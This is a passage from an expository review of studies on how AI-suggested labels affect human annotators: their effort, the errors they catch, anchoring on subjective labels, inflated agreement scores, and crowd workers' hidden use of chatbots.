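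Feedback may also have made a difference. The fact-checkers saw the gold label after every statement, so they kept learning how often the machine and their own searches were right. The recruiters could learn about their tool from only eight résumés. If errors were equally likely on each résumé, about 27% of recruiters with the 85%-accurate tool would have seen it make no mistakes, compared with 10% of those with the 75%-accurate tool. Most annotators are more like the recruiters, because they seldom learn whether a particular label was right.

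The stakes are harder to compare. The recruiters charged by the hour and believed they were screening candidates for a client who might hire them again, so they had some reason to be thorough. That could explain why they took more time when warned that the tool was unreliable. Neither experiment varied the pay, so neither shows how people would respond if mistakes cost them more.

Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may sometimes get better results from less accurate AI. The stoplight policy gives some evidence against deliberately making a machine less informative. It replaced exact probabilities with three broad levels, and fact-checkers worked no harder and were no more accurate than when they saw the exact probabilities. A closer test would give people tools that differ in accuracy but are described in the same words, and include a group without any tool.

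### When time is a poor measure of effort

People can spend as long as before on an item while paying less attention to it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track how much of each board a student examined and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others inspected boards after a robot had pretended to inspect them, and saw its supposed finds marked in red. The researchers had supplied these marks.

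The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the experiment but missed five in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Yet both groups uncovered around 90% of the boards' area, spent similar amounts of time and said that they had tried hard. The researchers could detect a difference only by counting defects that they knew the robot had missed.

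Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the mouse but looked less attentively. Those students had already searched 240 pictures without finding a defect the robot had missed, so they had little reason to expect one. But the students working alone had also had more practice, because they had been finding defects themselves in the same 240 pictures. The experiment can't separate the effects of less attention and less practice, and it was too small to detect modest differences in time.

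This result also affects how to read the fact-checking experiment. The estimate that effort crowd-out barely damaged people's own evidence assumes that time, clicks and reported use of sources capture all the effort that matters. If people also read their search results less carefully, the estimate of the damage would be too low. The V(x) curve would not have this problem, because it measures people's accuracy directly.

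The opposite problem occurs when AI makes thinking easier but adds other work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to do short tasks, such as adding two numbers or summarising a passage, either alone or with a chatbot. Other participants predicted how long the tasks would take.

| Average seconds per task | Working alone | With a chatbot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
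| Predicted | 99.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 |
| Actual | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

The actual time saved was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier tasks people were about ten seconds slower with the chatbot. Even so, participants who used it rated their mental effort at 1.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.4 for those who worked alone.

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also found no overall time saving in a related study of 1,237 people, although those using AI again reported less effort. On one logic puzzle, participants expected the chatbot to save more than two minutes, but it added almost two, mainly because they had to read long and confusing answers.

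In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people spent about 49 of their 86 seconds with the chatbot writing a prompt and 38 reading and using the reply. Without the prompt, they would have saved about 56 seconds, almost exactly what people had predicted. They may have forgotten to allow for the time it takes to write one. A suggested label appears without a prompt, so annotators could save more time than these participants did. However, Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions did not speed up the tagging of quotations.

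Using AI did not correct people's expectations. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with the chatbot and others do them alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had used the chatbot chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The chatbot group was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, even though it was. Annotators who say suggested labels save them time may be making the same mistake, so an employer would need to compare their times with those of people working without suggestions.

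## Do annotators catch the machine's mistakes?

Annotators who review suggested labels catch some kinds of mistakes far better than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues report that people spotted 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of numbers that broke the definition in their instructions.

On a task with a right answer, a reviewer can go wrong in two ways.

| | The suggested label is right | The suggested label is wrong |
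|---|---|---|
| The annotator accepts it | Correct | Undercorrection |
| The annotator rejects it | Overcorrection | Error caught |

The undercorrection rate is the share of wrong suggestions that annotators accept, and the overcorrection rate is the share of correct suggestions that they reject. In the earlier checking model, an annotator who checks has an undercorrection rate of 40% and an overcorrection rate of 5%. An annotator who accepts every suggestion has rates of 100% and 0%.

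How much each rate matters depends on the machine's accuracy. If the machine is right 90% of the time, an extra percentage point of overcorrection turns nine correct labels per thousand into errors, while an extra point of undercorrection leaves one more error per thousand uncorrected. Undercorrection includes both over-reliance and ordinary mistakes.

### Checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a sentence stating a figure "according to the AI", such as the company's Scope 3 emissions for 2020, and the annotator had to decide whether the figure was correct. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from other indirect sources such as business travel. Rules at the bottom of the screen explained which figures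 counted, such as those for the whole company instead of a single site.

The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They imitated mistakes that language models had made on similar tables, so they knew which suggestions were wrong and why. Annotators earned £1.95 for ten tables. The researchers varied three features of the task, each with two versions, and randomly assigned annotators to the eight possible combinations.

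| Feature | First version | Second version | Effect of the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a suggestion | Mark it as incorrect | Mark it as incorrect and enter the correct value | Fewer rejections, more undercorrection, less overcorrection |
| First three suggestions | All right | All wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

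These effects concern the last seven tables, where everyone saw the same four wrong suggestions and three right ones. Annotators judged about two-thirds of them correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%, and rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%. Rejecting a wrong figure counted as correct even if the annotator didn't supply the right figure, so the accuracy of the resulting data could be lower.

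The extra step of entering a value made people reject fewer suggestions, for at least two possible reasons. Some may have noticed an error and let it pass to avoid the work. Others may have vaguely doubted a suggestion, checked the table for the right value, and found that the suggestion was correct. The second reason would help explain why overcorrection fell.

The extra step did not lower accuracy, because the two effects offset each other. People who had to enter a value were right 68% of the time and the others 66%, a statistically significant difference that disappeared when the researchers adjusted for annotators' characteristics and the time they took.

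This balance depends on the unusually high share of wrong suggestions. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, accuracy stays the same if undercorrection rises by three percentage points and overcorrection falls by four. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by 3.3 points, even though annotators would leave more of its errors uncorrected. A developer who mainly wants to find the machine's errors would therefore have more reason to avoid the extra step than one who wants the most accurate labels. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of annotators judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that annotators don't make extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

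More surprisingly, three wrong suggestions at the start changed nothing. In that version of the task, seven of the ten suggestions were wrong, compared with four in the other. Annotators may have judged each table on its own, or three examples may have been too few to change their existing opinions about AI. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that people annotating the grammar of an Alsatian dialect did adapt their correction effort to how good the suggestions seemed. The two results may be compatible, because a longer task gives annotators more chance to learn how reliable a machine is.

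The bonus was probably too small to test whether money helps. An annotator with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the basic pay. Money also can't help people apply a definition they don't understand. Some annotators told the researchers they enjoyed the task, and Beck and colleagues suspect many were already trying hard.

The time an annotator spent on a table gave little sign of whether they had noticed a problem. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on those with right ones. After adjustment for other differences, slower annotators accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

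### Sceptics and the word "AI"

A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation in a seemingly unrelated survey. Those with more negative attitudes accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity.

Sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, but this reduced their accuracy only a little in this experiment because most of the suggestions were wrong. If someone becomes more suspicious and rejects an extra 10% of all suggestions, without getting any better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, their accuracy rises by about 1.4 percentage points on these seven tables but falls by 8 points with a machine that is right 90% of the time. Sceptics may well have checked more carefully too, but an employer can't assume that they would still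 be the better reviewers of an accurate machine.

Everyone in the emissions experiment believed that the suggestions came from AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have corrected a colleague's work more readily. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an algorithm. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair mark 8, and others saw only one, which made it 2.

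When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one, compared with about 1.6 points for those who thought it came from AI. After adjusting for teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, its supposed source made no significant difference.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers deferred to the strict algorithm because it seemed competent. The evidence for this is weak, since teachers rated competence only after choosing a mark and, on average, rated the algorithm as less competent than the colleague. The experiment shows more clearly that errors remain even when the answer is easy to work out. Whether the strict grader was described as an algorithm or a colleague, teachers' marks stayed well below the fair mark, although some teachers may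 have disagreed with a scheme that gave every answer equal weight.

### Faster tagging and more systematic errors

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether suggestions made the labels better or worse. The creators of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of tagged English text, had made that comparison for part-of-speech tagging, which means marking each word as a noun, an adjective and so on. They reported in 1993 that tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting a machine's tags and produced about 50% more errors.

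Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, looked more closely at what kind of errors remained. They trained eight versions of a tagging program, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%, and worked with two annotators, one of whom had tagged text before and was more accurate throughout. Both annotators tagged 50 sentences by hand. They later tagged the same sentences again, half with suggestions from the best version and half with suggestions from one that was 81.6% accurate.

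| Annotator | Accuracy of the program | Annotator's accuracy alone | Annotator's accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 96.4% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Experienced | 81.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less experienced | 96.4% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less experienced | 81.6% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less experienced annotator's accuracy rose three percentage points with the best program but ended less than one point above the program's, so much of the improvement could have come from accepting its tags. The experienced annotator's accuracy fell 2.3 points with the weaker program, or about 12 extra mistakes in 523 words and punctuation marks. Fort and Sagot blamed these mistakes on a lapse in concentration because they were so obvious. Both annotators said they had concentrated more when tagging by hand but had also felt more likely to overlook something.

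Correcting a program's tags improved annotators' speed much more than their accuracy. Tagging ten sentences by hand took one annotator about 7.5 minutes and the other 11.5, while correcting the best program's tags took each about 2.5 minutes. Correction times were similar for all programs that were at least 81.6% accurate. Fort and Sagot suggest that once errors are fairly rare, annotators spend most of their time reading.

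The experienced annotator's errors also changed. They were fairly random without suggestions, but a new pattern appeared with the best program: the annotator wrongly tagged four past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program made systematically. The other annotator made the same kind of mistake four times, but had often confused the two categories when working alone, so the program may have failed to prevent those errors rather than caused them.

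Agreement between the two annotators nevertheless rose. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.947 without suggestions and 0.983 with the best program. Some of the rise came from one annotator becoming more accurate, but some came from the annotators keeping the same wrong tags, so a project manager who saw only the agreement score could overestimate how much the data had improved.

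This problem affects how we interpret other studies from the period. Lingren and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, found that suggestions saved time when people marked medical terms in clinical trial announcements. Beck and colleagues list this study among those that judged quality by agreement between annotators.

The tagging experiment had only two annotators, and they had already tagged the same sentences once by the time they saw the suggestions. Practice could therefore explain some of the less experienced annotator's improvement, but it can't easily explain why the experienced annotator got worse.

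### When suggestions help experts

An earlier study of Hindi and Bangla tagging, which Fort and Sagot cite, found that suggestions influenced trained annotators less than untrained ones. Research with language models also gives some reason to think that experts use suggestions selectively.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, studied people who code news reports for the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks around the world. Training for the job takes weeks, and all the annotators had at least a master's degree. They recorded nine facts about each of 212 events, such as the country, weapon and number of people killed. Suggestions from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, cut their annotation time by 25%.

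The annotators used about 60% of the suggestions. They accepted the model's answer for the country 92% of the time but its answer for the exact location only about 40% of the time, often because it had named a region when they wanted a village. When they worked without seeing the model's answers, their own answers matched the model's about 55% of the time. Since this is close to 60%, the annotators may have reached most of the accepted answers without the suggestions. The comparison is rough because the 60% counts choices on a screen and the 55% counts matching text.

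Gu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more with one another when they had suggestions, which the researchers took as a sign that the suggestions helped. The higher agreement could equally be the effect that Fort and Sagot found. The study firmly establishes that the suggestions save time, but it doesn't show how many of the model's errors the experts caught.

In *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists labeled 893 cancer reports with a model's suggestions and 196 of the same reports without them. A standard measure of agreement differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, which the researchers take as evidence that the suggestions did not systematically influence the pathologists. But both pathologists co-wrote the study, so they had more reason than most reviewers to be careful. The small average difference could also hide larger effects on a few kinds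 of information.

Suggestions can make expert data more accurate. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) compared manual and AI-assisted extraction of facts from patients' records. Reviewers with AI were faster and at least as accurate. They did better on details such as a family history of cancer, which might appear only once in a long series of notes. Reviewers could easily miss such a mention when searching by hand, but with a suggestion they only had to confirm it.

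### Which mistakes survive review?

Suggestions prevented omissions in the patient records, but they can also cause them. Fort and colleagues reported in 2009 that people marking names in a text tended to overlook names the machine had not marked. A missing suggestion is harder to catch than a wrong one because there is no mark for the reviewer to check against the text. Whether suggestions reduce omissions therefore depends on how many of the relevant passages the machine finds.

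The emissions experiment gives the best evidence on which errors people notice when the machine makes a suggestion. The right-hand column below shows how often a majority vote of three annotators would be correct at these rates if their mistakes were independent.

| Suggested figure | Annotators who judged it correctly | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt, such as with two digits confused | 82% | 91% |
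| From the wrong year or scope | about 77% | 87% |
| Wrong under the definition | 31% | 23% |
| Right, but hard to recognise as right | 21% | 11% |

An annotator can catch a miscopied figure by comparing two numbers, and a figure from the wrong year by checking the column heading. A figure that breaks the definition does appear in the table, often under a plausible heading, so the annotator has to understand the definition to reject it. The figure in the last row, from BlackBerry's report, was correct, but recognising this required knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions from the average electricity supply where they operate or from the electricity they have contracted to buy.

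Each row is based on very few tables, so other examples of the same kind of error could be easier or harder. People might also have made the same mistakes about definitions without seeing the machine's suggestion. Even so, the pattern suggests that asking more people would help with careless errors but make conceptual ones worse, because most annotators misunderstood the rule.

Checking annotators against gold labels works only if the people who wrote the gold labels understood the rule better than the annotators did. The emissions gold labels came from a project in which non-experts reviewed figures that a language model had extracted, and experts then reviewed the non-experts' work. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (Beck, Steinberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts agreed with one of the non-experts in 97% of cases. That may mean the non-experts were usually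 right, but if an expert also accepted a plausible error, the gold label contains it.

The terrorism database offers more examples of errors that look reasonable. Its rules classify an assassination with explosives as an assassination, but the model tended to label it a bombing. Models also often gave an answer when the news reports contained none. Most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested identified only about a quarter of the cases with missing information. To catch a made-up casualty figure, an annotator has to read every report about the event and confirm that none gives a figure.

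Some of these errors are easier to prevent than to catch. When Gu and colleagues added the database's definitions to the instructions, the model's answers improved significantly for six of the nine facts, including the type of attack. Annotators then have fewer conceptual mistakes to find.

Without such prevention, review removes more of the easy errors than the hard ones, so hard errors make up a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 mistakes, half of them misspellings and half errors of definition, and annotators correct every mistake they notice. At the detection rates in the emissions experiment, 435 mistakes would remain, and 79% of them would be errors of definition.

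The remaining errors are also the ones a model is most likely to learn. Errors of definition recur whenever the same situation does, which gives the model a consistent pattern to imitate, while misspellings differ from one item to the next. If reviewers keep accepting the label "bombing" for assassinations with explosives, a model trained on their labels will learn to make the same mistake, and it will score well on any test whose gold labels contain it.

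## What happens to labels on which people reasonably disagree?

Many items have no single right label. Two careful annotators can disagree about whether a joke is offensive, whether an email sounds rude, or which of two correct answers is better. Accepting the machine's label on such an item isn't a mistake, so researchers can't count undercorrections as they did with emissions figures. They can still measure whether suggestions change the mix of labels people give. In one large experiment, a majority of annotators applied 40% of a model's labels without having seen them, and more than 80% after seeing them.

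### What a split vote records

Suppose ten people judge two jokes. None finds the first offensive, and four find the second offensive. A majority vote labels both "not offensive", so a model trained on majority labels can't learn that the second joke would offend many people. A developer who keeps the counts can instead train the model to predict 0% for the first joke and 40% for the second. Researchers call these proportions soft labels.

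The size of a split also matters for preference labels. Under the standard formula for reward models, a 60–40 split in favour of answer B implies that B's score should be about 0.4 higher than A's, while a 90–10 split implies a difference of about 2.2. If suggested labels turn the first split into the second, the reward model learns to score B far above A, even though people only slightly preferred it.

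Annotation projects have traditionally tried to minimise disagreement. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that this assumes every item has one true label and neglects items with several plausible answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes a growing literature that makes the same case against reducing repeated judgements to a majority label.

Disagreement often has a pattern that carelessness would not produce. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of TikTok comments, one annotator labelled 37% of comments anti-immigrant, while the other five labelled between 16% and 29%. That annotator's rate was 40 percentage points above the others' on comments about welfare and economic competition, but within a few points of theirs on clear-cut comments. Someone who clicked at random would have differed from the others on the clear-cut comments too. *Beyond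 Black-Box Labels* (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial documents, where disagreement was concentrated in a few criteria and matched the points on which experts disagreed.

Labels can depend on who the annotators are. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a study of tweets from Chicago in which members of the local community flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. The review also reports that annotators hide their own opinions when an employer may refuse to pay for answers that deviate from its instructions. Even labels made without AI help can therefore understate how much people disagree.

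### Anchoring and learning from a suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information one sees when making a judgement. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. In annotation, it means that annotators move closer to a suggested label than any evidence it brings to their attention would justify.

Annotators can also learn from a suggestion. It may lead them to notice a phrase they skimmed over or remember a category they had forgotten. They then change their minds because of something in the item, which could have persuaded them without the machine's label.

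A quotation in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model's suggestion anchored an annotator or helped them notice something they had missed. A New Yorker praises a place that offers activities for children and helps people get jobs. The model suggested the tag "Employers", which the instructions reserve for employers as a factor in health decisions. An annotator who accepts the tag because the speaker mentions jobs is probably anchoring, since the speaker mentions no health decision. If the speaker had briefly mentioned a vaccine clinic at work, the same suggestion could have helped an annotator who overlooked that remark. In both cases, the developer would see only that the annotator had applied the tag.

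### Tagging conversations about health and city life

Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara ran this experiment with crowd workers. They used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccines and the pandemic, and 200 from conversations in Boston about problems facing marginalised communities. For each New York quotation, annotators could apply any of 20 tags, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". For each Boston quotation, they could apply any of 41. Five annotators labelled each quotation, and a tag counted as the crowd's label if at least three applied it.

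Five groups of annotators labeled the New York quotations. One worked unaided, three saw GPT-4's suggestions (as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted tags), and one saw a list from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. For the Boston quotations, the researchers compared annotators who worked unaided with annotators who saw a list from GPT-4.

The abstract in the published proceedings gives 350 annotators, while the preprint gives 410. The plan required 350, because each of the seven groups had 200 quotations, each quotation needed five annotators, and each annotator was to label 20 quotations. The researchers reassigned some unfinished tasks, which may explain the higher figure.

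Annotators took longer on average when they had suggestions. They spent 54 seconds on each New York quotation without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted tags and about 78 seconds with a list from GPT-4. Annotators with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference.

People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They did not do significantly better on test questions, whose answers nearly everyone had agreed on beforehand, but their labels moved much closer to the model's.

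| Annotators who had to apply a tag | GPT-4's tags that met this standard, without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of presenting GPT-4's suggestions. Unanimous agreement was most common when the tags were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

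A majority vote can turn a moderate influence on individual annotators into a large change in the final label. Suppose each annotator has a 45% chance of applying a particular tag unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that at least three of five annotators apply it then rises from 41% to 84%. Three of every ten annotators still reject the suggestion, but the majority label usually hides their disagreement.

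### How the model's score rose

Schroeder and colleagues also measured how accurate the models would appear if a developer treated the crowd's labels as gold labels. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the model's tags that the crowd also applied, with recall, the share of the crowd's tags that the model found. If p is precision and r is recall,

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

An F1 score of 1 means the model and the crowd agree perfectly. Suppose a model applies a tag to 20 quotations and an unaided crowd applies it to 10, with six quotations tagged by both. Precision is 30%, recall is 60% and F1 is 0.40. If the crowd sees the model's suggestions and applies the tag to 15 quotations, 14 of which the model also chose, F1 rises to 0.80 even though the model's tags haven't changed.

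In the New York data, GPT-4's average score across the 20 tags rose from 0.47 against unaided labels to 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison using Llama's list. The largest increase for any tag was from 0.20 to 0.76, for GPT-4 on "Health Education & Support". This test is partly circular because it compares each model with labels that the model influenced.

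The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the speakers. Without GPT-4's list, the crowd tagged only four quotations as "Basing decisions on data", the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions. With the list, it tagged 19, as many as "Getting back to normal". A health department using the second set of labels might put more effort into publishing statistics about vaccines. An agreement score might not reveal this shift, since *Not in My Backyard* (2025) notes that F1 can hide a change in how often a label appears.

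### Experts, and a warning that did not help

A small study found a similar shift among experts, although they may be harder to influence than crowd workers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four experts in international policy analyse interviews about AI policy in India. Two first drew up a list of topics unaided and ended with 27. The other two, who saw 22 topics from GPT-4, ended with 12 and mostly grouped or removed the model's topics instead of adding their own.

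All four then agreed on a list of 20 topics, including five that the model had missed. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping even though it came up in only about 6% of the material.

The experts next assigned these 20 topics to paragraphs in four new interviews. For each interview, one expert saw GPT-4's suggestions and another did not. In all four, experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its suggestions. Average agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words per minute compared with 96, excluding one expert who was delayed by interruptions.

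Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored and biased the experts. The shift is good evidence that the suggestions influenced the experts, although there were only four experts, and different ones labelled each interview with and without suggestions. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the experts may have had good reasons to accept some topics. They at first found the model's labels too general but grew more comfortable with them, which could mean that they learned to use the labels or that they became less critical.

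A follow-up, *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a warning would help. Six analysts looked for topics in 23 school improvement plans from Missouri. In one condition, the instructions warned analysts about anchoring and asked them to be sceptical of the suggestions. The table shows the results for the 12 plans in the second stage, where analysts assigned topics from an agreed list.

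| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 55% | 73% | 71% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning barely reduced agreement with the model. In the first stage, when analysts made their own topic lists, the two who received the warning even had more topics in common with the model than the two who saw suggestions without the warning. With two people in each group, this could easily be due to chance.

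Another weakness of the second stage is that analysts did the three conditions in the order shown. Practice could explain why they were fastest at the end. They had also just used suggestions without a warning and may have carried on in the same way. The study therefore shows that a warning doesn't reliably solve the problem, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

The order of the tasks is also a problem in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026). Annotators labelled one set of social media comments about housing by themselves, then corrected a model's labels on another set. The labels included how concerned the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's labels did not change in the same way between the two sets, so a difference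 in the comments probably doesn't explain the change. But the annotators had more experience by the second round, which could have raised their agreement even without the model's suggestions.

### Agreement on when, but not on what

Higher agreement does no harm if people stop disagreeing only about trivial details. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) reports a pilot designed to separate trivial from meaningful disagreement. Eighteen volunteers marked where events began and ended in ambiguous videos, named each event and said whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos with AI suggestions and five without.

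With suggestions, annotators spent an average of 146 seconds per video, down from 190, and agreed more with one another, mostly on timing. The spread in the end times they chose for the same event fell by 42%, while the variety of event names hardly changed. The split between "normal" and "abnormal" narrowed only slightly.

The volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, gave new labels to half, and reversed 32% of the normal or abnormal judgements. They may have resisted the suggestions because so many fitted badly, so a model that gives more plausible answers might anchor people more.

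Suggestions can anchor annotators even if the labels stay equally varied. If suggestions reduce the share of people who call an event normal from 70% to 30%, opinion is just as divided but the majority has reversed. Gutiérrez and colleagues checked for such shifts by comparing each person's labels with a consensus, and found that the labels were equally close to it with and without suggestions. However, the consensus for each video came from all six people who had labelled it, on average half of them with suggestions, so any influence from the suggestions would have moved the consensus too.

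### Could higher agreement mean fewer careless errors?

A supporter of suggested labels could argue that unaided annotators disagree largely because they overlook things, and there is some evidence for this. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 pieces of text for clues about the speaker. An expert later reviewed cases where people and a model disagreed, and found that the model had identified several clues the annotators missed, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that something didn't look vegetarian. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that language models can identify and correct errors in subjective labels.

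Omissions could explain part of the shift in New York. With 20 possible tags, people can easily forget one, and a majority vote doesn't restore a tag that most of them overlooked. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided crowd, with an F1 of 0.62. One would expect this if both models were right and the crowd was careless, but also if the models shared an interpretation of the tags that differed from people's.

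The test questions give some evidence against the careless-error explanation, because suggestions did not significantly reduce failures on them. But each annotator answered only two, so this comparison could have missed an improvement. Careless annotators might also accept suggestions instead of clicking at random, which would increase agreement without making anyone more careful.

An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying the suggestion. Suppose 30% of careful annotators would call a comment offensive, but 20% of all annotators click at random, so 34% of the labels are "offensive". The researcher shows some annotators the suggestion "offensive", others "not offensive" and the rest no suggestion.

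| Suggestion | "Offensive" labels if suggestions only prevent carelessness | If a quarter of annotators copy the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 34% |
| "Offensive" | 30% | 50.5% |
| "Not offensive" | 30% | 25.5% |

Two groups shown different suggestions for the same item should produce the same results if suggestions only make people more careful, and different results if suggestions pull people towards a particular answer. Schroeder and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test, since GPT-4 and Llama sometimes suggested different tags for the same quotation. A researcher could check whether each group tended to choose the tags its model had suggested.

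A difference between the groups could still come from learning, because each suggestion might draw annotators' attention to different evidence. To test this, the researcher could show another group only the words that support a suggestion, without the label. Annotators are probably responding to the evidence if the words alone change as many minds as the label does, but anchoring is the more likely explanation if the label changes many more.

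The researcher also needs to know which disagreements were real before annotators saw any suggestions. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023) recommend having the same person label the same items again later, and found that language researchers rarely report doing this. If people often change their own answers, much of the disagreement on an item is noise. If each person gives the same answer twice but people disagree with one another, the split reflects stable opinions, and suggestions that remove it also remove information from the data.

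Outside an experiment, a developer can record people's own opinions by asking for a label before showing the machine's, as *WhoSaidIt* did. Annotators can then correct an oversight without erasing their first answer. However, the machine's label can't save them time on the first judgement, and this method protects that judgement only if they haven't already consulted a chatbot in another window.

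## How often do annotators have a model do the task for them?

In June 2023, researchers estimated that between a third and a half of the workers on one online writing task had used a language model. A 2026 study that examined workers' chat histories found that they had used ChatGPT for help with only 1% of submissions, across all kinds of research tasks. Differences in task, platform and measurement method all contribute to the gap, and neither study gives a rate for preference labels.

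### Clues from writing style and keystrokes

The earlier estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 study, so they already had summaries that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write 320 summaries of the same 16 abstracts, then trained a small language model to tell the two kinds apart. It correctly classified 99% of summaries it had not seen before, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it.

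The new workers produced 46 usable summaries. The classifier gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% probability of coming from ChatGPT, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability. These two cut-offs produce the published range of 33% to 46%. Allowing for the small sample widens that range to 20% to 61%.

To check the classifier's results, the researchers also recorded keystrokes, which the classifier did not use. Workers typed five summaries entirely in the answer box, and the classifier labelled all five as human-written. In the other 41, workers pasted some text, which could have come from the abstract. But 13 of these had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier attributed 10 of the 13 to ChatGPT, as one would expect if workers were pasting in a chatbot's answer.

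The same method can't detect copied multiple-choice labels, because they lack the recognisable style of a chatbot's summary. A chatbot's choice of B in the Nobel example looks the same as anyone else's. Annotators also click on their answer, so there may be no pasted text to record.

The estimated rate may not apply to multiple-choice labels either. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. Choosing between two short answers takes less effort than writing 100 words, and an annotator who used a chatbot would first have to give it the question and both answers. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, writing the prompt took more than half of the time people spent using a chatbot. Annotators would be more tempted to use a chatbot for items that require them to search for information or compare two long answers.

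### Asking workers not to use AI

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that about a third of 168 workers used a language model when the instructions did not mention AI. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task that combined different requests with different obstacles to copying.

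| Estimated use of a language model | Ordinary page | Abstract shown as an image | Copy-and-paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut estimated use by about two-fifths. The request alone reduced it much less, even though it warned workers that the researchers would be monitoring them.

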